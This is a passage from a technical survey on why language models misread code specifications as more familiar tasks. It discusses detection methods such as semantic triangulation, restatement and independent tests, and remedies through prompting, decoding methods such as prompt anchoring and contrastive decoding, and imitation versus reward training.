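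Comparing sampled programs can reveal a misreading even when most of them are wrong. If one program follows the specified reading and the others do not, any input on which their outputs differ can serve as a test. The user then only has to decide which output is right, without having to think of the wrong reading first.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* describes a way to make wrong programs less likely to agree with each other. In one contest problem, GPT-4o produced the same wrong behaviour in 23% of samples and the right behaviour in 7%, so a vote would choose the wrong program. The cause was an ordinary bug, not a misreading. The method also has the model solve a transformed version of the problem, such as its inverse, and accepts a program only if it is consistent with a solution to that version. With GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash,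 the method raised the probability of choosing a correct program by 16% over earlier methods.

The method should help detect a misreading only if the transformed problem does not suggest the same common task. The model also writes the transformed description. If it has already misread the original, it may describe the wrong task in the new version, and the two solutions will then agree.

### Restating the specification from the code

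Another check is to describe the program in words and compare the description with the specification. A description of `return max(digits)` would be something like "returns the largest element of the list", which differs from the largest number that the digits can form. Whoever writes the description should work from the code alone, because comments are unreliable evidence of what the code does. Gemma-2-2B could write the wrong loop directly below a correct statement of the digits task.

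In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on formal specifications, which state what a program or theorem guarantees in a form a computer can check. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array, but the formal version specified an array without its last element. Claude Haiku 4.5 described the formal version without seeing the requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared this description with the requirement and spotted the difference.

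Across 3,234 pairs in four formal languages, this procedure scored 87.9 to 93.1%, compared with 79.6 to 84.0% for a single request that showed Sonnet both the requirement and the formal version. The score is the average of the share of matching pairs accepted and the share of mismatched pairs rejected. Letting Haiku see the requirement lowered the score by 0.8 to 3.0 points, which supports keeping the description independent of it.

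Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. When Amster and colleagues gave the single request the same guidance about harmless rewordings and typical mismatches, it caught 95.9% of the mismatches in the language Lean, compared with 88.4% for the two-step procedure. The mismatches mostly came from deliberate edits, and the models were not given program bodies, so the scores may not hold for natural misreadings in ordinary code.

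False alarms are a problem when models review code. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that models often rejected correct code as not matching its description, and more often with more complex prompts.

Tian and Chen (2025), in *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation*, apply restatement to whole programs. Their tool, Specine, has a model write a structured description of the code, covering its purpose, inputs and outputs, and compares that description with the original specification. Specine does this only if the program has failed a test, either supplied with the problem or written by the model, so it never makes the comparison for a program that passes its tests, even if the model misread the specification.

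The description can also be wrong. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026) checked a specification recovered from the code of a system called CardDemo by having a model answer questions about the program from that specification alone. The model's answers agreed with the code 59% of the time at first and 89% after revisions.

### When the tests share the misreading

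When a model tests its own program, a program that passes can be more likely to be wrong than an untested one. Suppose the model chooses the common reading instead of the specified one with probability 5/6 when it writes the program, and again, independently, when it writes the expected output of a test that distinguishes the two readings. The program passes in 26 of 36 cases, and in 25 of those both the program and the test follow the common reading. About 96% of passing programs are therefore wrong, compared with 83% of programs before testing. In the other ten cases the program fails the test, but in five of them the program is right and the test is wrong.

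The paper on semantic triangulation describes a problem that required choosing at least as many black balls as white ones. The model's program always chose equal numbers. The model separately wrote a formal condition to check the output, but the condition contained the same mistake, so the wrong program passed.

The two readings are also rarely independent, because the model usually sees its program before it writes the tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured the effect with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model wrote tests for its own faulty programs. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written later in the same conversation as the program detected about 14% of faults, while tests written from the task description in a new conversation detected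 about 25%.

Repeating the description did little to counter the influence of the code. In fresh conversations, tests based on both the description and the code detected only 1.9 points more faults than tests based on the code alone. Asking the model to reason step by step did not restore the lost detection either. Coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, did not reveal the problem, because it was above 95% for every model, both in the same conversation and in a new one.

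These figures probably apply less to misreadings than to subtler bugs. Konstantinou and colleagues excluded programs that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, and for each task they kept the faulty program that failed the fewest. A program that solves a different task will often fail most tests, so this selection probably removed many misreadings. They also did not count how many of the remaining faults were misreadings.

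In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) found the same influence with 11 models and 318 methods from real Java projects. They counted tests that pass on the buggy code but fail on the fixed version. In one case, a method should have treated "abc" as equal to the same text stored in a different type of object, but the buggy code returned false. A model given this code wrote a test expecting false.

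Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of such tests by replacing the code in the prompt with a model-written description of what it was meant to do. Adding the description without removing the code was not enough. People wrote the bugs in this study, so it shows how wrong code affects tests, not how often a model misreads the same specification twice. Nobody seems to have measured that directly. Doing so would require collecting programs based on a misreading, having the same model write tests in new conversations that distinguish the two readings, and counting how many tests expect the output of the common reading.

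Comparing the code with a second model's may help, because a misreading would then escape detection only if both models made it. Ravuri and Amarasinghe found that their two models tended to disagree on problems that one of them had confidently misread. But if frequency in public text causes the misreading, models trained on similar text may well share it.

A person who knows what the program is for is a more independent source of expected outputs. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) suggests that reviewing the model's outputs is a weaker check. It is safer to have the model suggest only inputs, as Ravuri and Amarasinghe did, and to work out the expected outputs by hand before running the program.

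## Reducing the error by prompting, decoding and training

Separating tests reveal a misreading only after the model has written the program. To prevent the error, a user can change the prompt or let the model reason for longer, and someone who runs the model can also change its decoding or its training. Most of the evidence for these remedies is indirect, coming from overall accuracy on programming problems or from similar errors in mathematics, riddles and factual questions.

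### Contrastive wording and examples

In the odds calculation, a prompt cannot change the prior odds, but it can change the likelihood ratio. One way to do this is to name the common reading and rule it out. For the digits problem, a user might write:

> Use every digit once to form a single integer, and return the largest integer possible. Do not return the largest digit. For [1, 2, 3], return 321, not 3.

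Someone who wanted the largest digit would almost never write the second sentence. If a person who wants the specified task is 100 times as likely to write it, odds of 5 to 1 for the common reading become 20 to 1 against it.

A model may give the sentence much less weight than that. The sentence mentions the largest digit again, which may make a model that ignores the word "not" more likely to return that digit. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 overshadowing experiments, Llama-2-7B ignored negation more often than it ignored rare times, places or genders.

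*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle that included an explicit statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic exercise in moving discs between pegs. A reasoning model treated the statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Stating the rule positively first is therefore safer, because the instruction is then complete without the negative sentence.

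Repeating the rule is less promising, because it adds no new information. Zhang and colleagues tried it in 19 combinations of model and task. The error rate rose in ten and fell in nine, never by much more than six percentage points. On questions about celebrities, Llama-2-7B was wrong 82.7% of the time with the original prompt, 83.3% with the neglected condition repeated, and 81.4% with extra instructions to satisfy every condition. These models are small and old, and newer ones may respond better to emphasis.

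A sensible prompt states the intended reading in words and includes an example whose expected output the common reading cannot produce. Such an example should be the strongest evidence a prompt can contain, but in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B followed words more reliably than tests.

The main drawback of putting a separating example in the prompt is that the user has to think of the common reading first. The user should also keep a second separating example out of the prompt to check the program. Austin and colleagues found that their 2021 model usually wrote programs that worked on new inputs, but occasionally it only reproduced the answers from the prompt.

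### Hints from people and questions from the model

A person who has seen the wrong program can write a more precise correction. Austin and colleagues tested this in 2021 by having people reply to failed programs with short hints in plain English. Their model solved 30% of the problems without help and 65% after four turns of conversation.

The hints do not explain all of the improvement, because each turn also gave the model another attempt, and this model gained a lot from extra attempts even without advice. Some hints also supplied details missing from the original prompt, so they resolved ambiguities rather than misreadings. The result is best read as early evidence that a model can use a correction once someone has noticed the error. That person must still know what the program should do and check each new version.

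A model could ask the user to choose between readings before it writes any code. This suits ambiguous requests, such as "Output the square of A + B". It helps less when the model misreads a clear specification, because the user has already said which reading is correct, and a model that gives the common reading a probability of 98% has little reason to ask.

A user can get around this by requiring the comparison every time, for instance by asking the model to name the most similar well-known task and explain how the requested one differs. In an experiment by Twist and colleagues, listing suitable languages first changed which one GPT-4o-mini used. That experiment concerned a default choice, though, and none of the studies described here measures whether such questions prevent misreadings of a clear specification.

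### Longer reasoning

Writing out its reasoning can help a model detect an unusual rule, but it can also lead the model to abandon the rule. Step-by-step prompting did not help older models with swapped operators, and Jang and colleagues found a similar problem in models trained to reason at length.

One dataset consists of well-known problems altered so that the familiar solution no longer works. It has 80 puzzles based on ten classics, and 84 mathematics problems. Of the mathematics problems, 34 come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest, and 50 from the hardest level of the MATH500 benchmark. A language model generated 1,100 altered mathematics problems, and a second model and a human expert kept only the 84 that were consistent, solvable and different in their answer from the original.

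The table shows the share of correct answers. Every model was instructed to reason step by step, so the table compares short reasoning with long reasoning. The rows for Qwen3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the same model with long reasoning switched on and off, while the last two rows compare related models.

| Model | Altered puzzles, short | Altered puzzles, long | Altered AIME, short | Altered AIME, long |
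|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 42.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% | 45.6% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

Long reasoning lowered the scores of the two Qwen3 models the most. It made almost no difference to Gemini on the puzzles, and QwQ-32B did better there than the model it was built from. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini solved only 39.2% and 29.5% of the puzzles, compared with 58.6% for ChatGPT-4o. The AIME column covers only 34 problems, so its smaller differences could be due to chance.

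Models often took account of the stated conditions and still answered wrongly. Jang and colleagues had another model judge whether the early part of each answer took account of these conditions. For Qwen3-32B with long reasoning, it did so in 96% of the puzzle answers, but only 38% of those answers were right. In the classic problem about breeding rabbits, the population grows as the Fibonacci sequence. One puzzle made the first pair "permanently infertile", so the population could never grow. A reasoning model dismissed this as too trivial, changed the condition to "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual sequence. Gemma-2-2B made a comparable error in code when it wrote the wrong loop below a correct comment.

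Jang and colleagues also measured how much of the reasoning followed the old solution. They compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems, then calculated the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Accuracy fell sharply only after this share reached about 40%. In wrong answers, the share tended to grow as the reasoning went on.

One remedy tried on Qwen3-32B was to stop the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and make the model answer. The other was to add a hint that the problem contained no typos and that the model should follow the instructions as given.

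| Qwen3-32B | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal long reasoning | 29.6% | 72.8% | 30.6% | 85.5% |
| Stopped after 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% | 42.0% | 68.0% |
| Most effective hint | 42.7% | 75.7% | 40.5% | 85.5% |

Stopping early helped with the altered problems but badly hurt performance on the ordinary ones, which need the extra reasoning. Giving the model a hint looks much more useful. Jang and colleagues correctly stress that the model kept making the same kind of error, but their best hint raised scores on altered problems by 10 to 13 points without lowering them on the originals. The other two hints raised scores by 1 to 8 points. Picking the best of three hints after seeing the results somewhat overstates its benefit.

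A similar sentence would be easy to add to a programming request, although nobody in this study tested it on code. One drawback is that the model would be more likely to implement any typing error in the specification.

### Altered riddles

Newer models make the same kind of error in short answers. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 popular riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, because Sunday is the horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, which is the next day.

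Nine models answered each riddle ten times. On average, they solved 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions, while the 100 people who took the same test solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86.0% of the altered riddles. The other eight models scored between 34.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 57.4% (Claude Haiku 4.5) on them, with GPT-5.4 at 43.3%. After a statistical adjustment for differences between riddles, the paper's estimates for the highest and lowest scores are 91.1% and 30.1%.

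Some of the altered riddles still end with "How is this possible?", which a model could reasonably take as evidence of a trick. But people saw the same question and mostly gave the plain answer.

The study also links the errors to memorised text. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and measured how closely it reproduced the rest. When a model remembered a riddle better, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the original and by 0.76 for the altered version. But memorisation did not make the error unavoidable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet they had the best and worst scores on the altered versions.

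None of the nine models used extended reasoning, so the study can't show whether it would have helped. Riddles and mathematics puzzles also differ from coding tasks. Unlike these models, a coding agent can run its program on an example from the specification, see that the output is wrong, and try to fix it.

### Amplifying the specification

Decoding methods adjust the model's token probabilities as it writes the program, without changing the prompt or the model itself. *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (Tian and Zhang, 2025) addresses the tendency of code models to pay less attention to the prompt as their output gets longer. Its method increases the influence of a chosen part of the prompt, called the anchored text, on the output.

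For every possible next token, a model computes a score called a logit, and decoding turns these scores into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of their odds. Let F(ω) be the logits that the model would produce if the anchored text counted ω times as much as usual. Two of these values are easy to get. F(1) is the ordinary prediction, and F(0) is the prediction when neutral placeholder tokens replace the anchored text. Tian and Zhang estimate the rest by drawing a straight line through these two points:

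F(ω) ≈ F(0) + ω × [F(1) − F(0)] = ω × F(1) + (1 − ω) × F(0)

When ω is greater than 1, the formula exaggerates whatever difference the anchored text makes. For the odds between two tokens, this means

new odds = odds with the text × (odds with the text / odds without it)^(ω − 1)

In the worked example for the digits problem, the odds of the common reading were 50 to 1 before the phrase "the largest number that can be formed" and 5 to 1 with it. If a model behaved exactly like that calculation and the user anchored the phrase, the method would give these odds:

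| Strength ω | Odds |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary decoding) | 5 to 1 for the common reading |
| 1.25 | 2.8 to 1 for the common reading |
| 1.7 | about even |
| 2 | 2 to 1 for the specified reading |

Tian and Zhang found that a strength of ω = 1.25 worked well across models and benchmarks. In this example, it is too weak to stop greedy decoding from writing the wrong program. Much higher strengths can reduce accuracy, which in their tests rose with ω up to a point and then fell.

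The formula also implies that the method fails in two cases. If the anchored text has no effect on the model, the odds are the same with and without it, and no strength will change them. If the text moves the model in the wrong direction, the method moves it further in that direction. Suppose a user wrote "ascending" but meant "descending", and the word moved the odds from even to 4 to 1 in favor of ascending order. At a strength of 2, the method would raise them to 16 to 1.

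A correct specification can have the same effect if the model misreads it. Tian and Zhang got their best results by anchoring the whole description, which in the digits problem includes the familiar words "largest number". If the odds of the common reading were even without the description and 5 to 1 in favour with it, an anchoring strength of 1.25 would raise them to 7.5 to 1. The method can correct a misreading only when the anchored text already shifts the model towards the right program, but not far enough.

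It worked well on ordinary benchmarks. For three of the six models tested, the table gives the percentage of problems solved by the first program each model wrote, before and after. MBPP refers to the hand-checked version of that benchmark.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 33.6 → 44.0 | 50.9 → 54.3 | 3.4 → 4.1 | 3.8 → 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 75.6 → 88.5 | 67.0 → 71.0 | 12.7 → 16.4 | 7.8 → 10.8 |
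| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 81.7 → 86.2 | 73.4 → 79.4 | 18.9 → 21.5 | 11.9 → 15.8 |

These gains are larger than a user should expect. Tian and Zhang applied the method only when the model's first program had failed the benchmark's own tests, so it could never break a correct program. Across the six models, the average gain on HumanEval was 7.4 points, but it fell to 4.7 when they applied the method without using test results.

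With the method always on, the average gain was 1.1 points for the shortest third of HumanEval prompts and 11.7 points for the longest third. A few models did slightly worse on short or medium prompts. The gain on long prompts is encouraging, since Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that models neglect a rare condition more often when it makes up a smaller part of the prompt. But Tian and Zhang did not count misreadings, and a method that helps a model retain details should also reduce many other errors.

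Anchoring only the words that programmers had marked as important raised HumanEval scores by an average of 3.66 points, compared with 5.48 for anchoring the whole description. Tian and Zhang suggest that different words matter at different points in generation, so anchoring a narrow selection can draw the model's attention away from the relevant ones. These averages cover all kinds of errors, and the result might differ for problems where the correct reading depends on a single phrase.

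The method increased decoding time by only 27%. It requires the model's logits, so it is mainly an option for people who run an open model themselves.

### Subtracting the common reading

Self-contrastive decoding uses the same two predictions more aggressively. Zhang and colleagues proposed it in their 2024 paper on overshadowing, and Zhang and colleagues developed it further in the 2025 paper that proposed the logarithmic law. The method first finds the neglected words by deletion, as in the detection method, and then scores each possible next token y by comparing the full prompt x with the prompt x′ that lacks those words:

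score(y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x′)

A token that is likely with or without the neglected words scores near zero, while a token that the words make much more likely scores high. The new odds between two tokens are the odds with the words divided by the odds without them. In the worked example, the odds against the specified reading are 5 to 1 with the words and 50 to 1 without them, so dividing gives odds of 10 to 1 in its favour.

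This removes the prior odds and keeps only the likelihood ratio. That is right for a user who has chosen every word carefully, but when a user writes loosely, it discards useful information about what people usually want. If the words the model would have neglected are themselves a mistake, the model can no longer use that information to correct them.

The subtraction can also promote very unlikely tokens. To limit this, the method keeps only tokens at least 1% as likely as the most likely one. Tokens that are plausible only with the full prompt get a separate, milder subtraction. These safeguards may not be enough for code, where most tokens are unrelated to the decisive phrase.

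Suppose the model has just written `def find_max(digits`. A closing bracket has a probability of 0.95 with or without the phrase, and a comma has 0.020 with it and 0.018 without. The bracket's score is zero and the comma's is slightly positive, so the method would pick the comma and add an input nobody requested. Selective Prompt Anchoring at a strength of 1.25 would still make the bracket about 46 times as likely as the comma. A version for code would have to apply the subtraction only where the readings differ.

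Neither paper reports results for code. In the 2024 tests, the method produced relative reductions in error rates of 11.2% to 39.4%. It helped less as the training data became more imbalanced. For Llama-2-7B and sequences of random tokens, the error rate fell from 56.3% to 38.5% when common examples outnumbered rare ones 10 to 1, but only from 96.1% to 82.6% at 100 to 1.

In the 2025 version, the test closest to following an unusual instruction uses proverbs that must end differently from their familiar form. Llama-2-7B-chat gave the required ending 28.8% of the time with greedy decoding, 30.1% with step-by-step reasoning and 34.7% when it reviewed its own answer. The new method raised this to 41.9%, a clear improvement, but the model still failed on more than half of the proverbs.

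### Imitation against reward

Training could remove the need for such corrections, but the kind of training matters. In imitation training, also called supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce reference solutions token by token. In reward-based training, the model writes its own programs and developers reward the ones that pass tests. The code-rewriting study by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the overshadowing papers) compared the two on BigCodeBench. The researchers trained on four-fifths of the tasks and used the remaining 228, with their semantic rewrites, for testing. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

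| Training | Accuracy on original tasks | Original tasks solved | Harmful Memorization Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2588 | 59 | 0.0717 |
| Imitation | 0.2763 | 63 | 0.1816 |
| Reward | 0.2675 | 61 | 0.0801 |

Training by imitation raised accuracy slightly but made the index two and a half times as high. The index combines similarity to the old solution with the drop in accuracy on rewritten tasks. Reward-based training raised accuracy a little less than imitation did and hardly changed the index. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern for two Qwen models.

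The training did not include the test tasks, so the model cannot have memorised their solutions in this stage. One explanation is that imitation rewards a model for writing the standard solution to a type of problem, whereas tests reward it only for code that works. But the evidence is weaker than the index suggests. The differences in accuracy come to only four tasks and two tasks. Imitation also teaches the model to write in the style of the benchmark's reference solutions, which would raise the similarity half of the index even if the model misread no more specifications than before. Similarity would have to increase two and a half times to explain the whole rise, so the change in style probably isn't the only cause. Counting the failing programs that pass the original task's tests would show whether the model misreads more specifications after imitation.

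Training for longer made the trade-off worse. Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B solved 93 tasks at the point in its imitation training where it did best on validation data and 97 at a later point, while the index rose from 0.1864 to 0.2216. Developers who save several versions of a model could use rewritten tasks to choose between them.

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with a different task. The model sees a short program with a hidden value, along with the program's output for one input, and has to work out what the output would have been for another input. For example, if a program adds a hidden number to its input and returns 5 for the input 1, the hidden number is 4, so the input 3 would have given 7. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models only on programs built from if-else branches. They trained some models to imitate reasoning written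 by a stronger model and rewarded others for exact answers.

These are the scores for the 7-billion-parameter model. They give partial credit when a question has several correct answers.

| Test programs | Before training | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-else branches, as in training | 38.8 | 75.8 | 81.7 |
| Longer if-else programs | 54.9 | 61.4 | 75.0 |
| Several hidden values | 21.6 | 24.9 | 40.3 |
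| While loops | 7.3 | 2.5 | 11.2 |

Imitation and reward-based training both worked on familiar programs, but only reward-based training improved performance on while loops. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worse on familiar programs after reward-based training, scoring 34.7 compared with 62.7 after imitation. Vashishtha and colleagues say imitation fails on programs with several hidden values, but their figures show gains from imitation on these programs at all three model sizes.

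These results match the code-rewriting study's finding that imitation transfers less well to changed tasks, but they do not concern misreading. The models identified the question correctly but had trouble answering it. When the imitation models struggled, they tended to list every possible hidden value or assume one, and did not answer a more common question instead.

Reward-based training needs tests that a computer can run for every training task, and the method that Zhang and colleagues used also needs three copies of the model. The tests must separate the specified reading from the common one. If none does, a program that follows the common reading earns the full reward, and training makes the misreading more likely. The tests for the MBPP problem about removing the first and last occurrence of a character did not separate the two readings.

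### Rebalancing and paired tasks

If an imbalance in the training data causes the error, the most direct remedy is to reduce the imbalance. The closest measurement comes from a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who used invented facts. Llama-2-7B's error rate for the time of an event was 70.5% at an imbalance of 100 to 1 and 45.7% at 10 to 1. If the error rate follows the logarithm of the ratio, each halving of the imbalance removes about 7.5 percentage points. The error rate would then still be about 21% at equal numbers, which the experiment did not test.

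Rebalancing a real corpus would be much harder. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers would first have to list all the conditions that might overshadow others, and consider this impossible in practice for generated text. Developers could rebalance a few known pairs, such as sums of squares and squares of sums, but changing a ratio of 100 to 1 into 10 to 1 would mean increasing the examples of the rare task tenfold or discarding 90% of the common ones. Rebalancing would also weaken the model's preference for the common task, which is often useful because many people who write an unclear request want that task.

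Training on paired specifications would avoid some of these problems. Each pair would contain a familiar task, a semantic rewrite with nearly the same wording, and a correct program for each. To fit both programs, a model would have to use the words that differ. The code-rewriting pipeline already produces such pairs, but Zhang and colleagues used the rewrites for evaluation. Fascendini and colleagues suggest training on altered riddles as future work. None of the studies described here counted misreadings after rebalancing a code corpus or training a model on paired specifications.

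Any such test would need to include many unaltered tasks. The models in the riddle study had apparently learned to answer any question that looked like a riddle as if it contained a trick. A model trained mostly on altered exercises could similarly learn to treat ordinary exercises as altered, and return 321 to a user who only wanted the largest digit.
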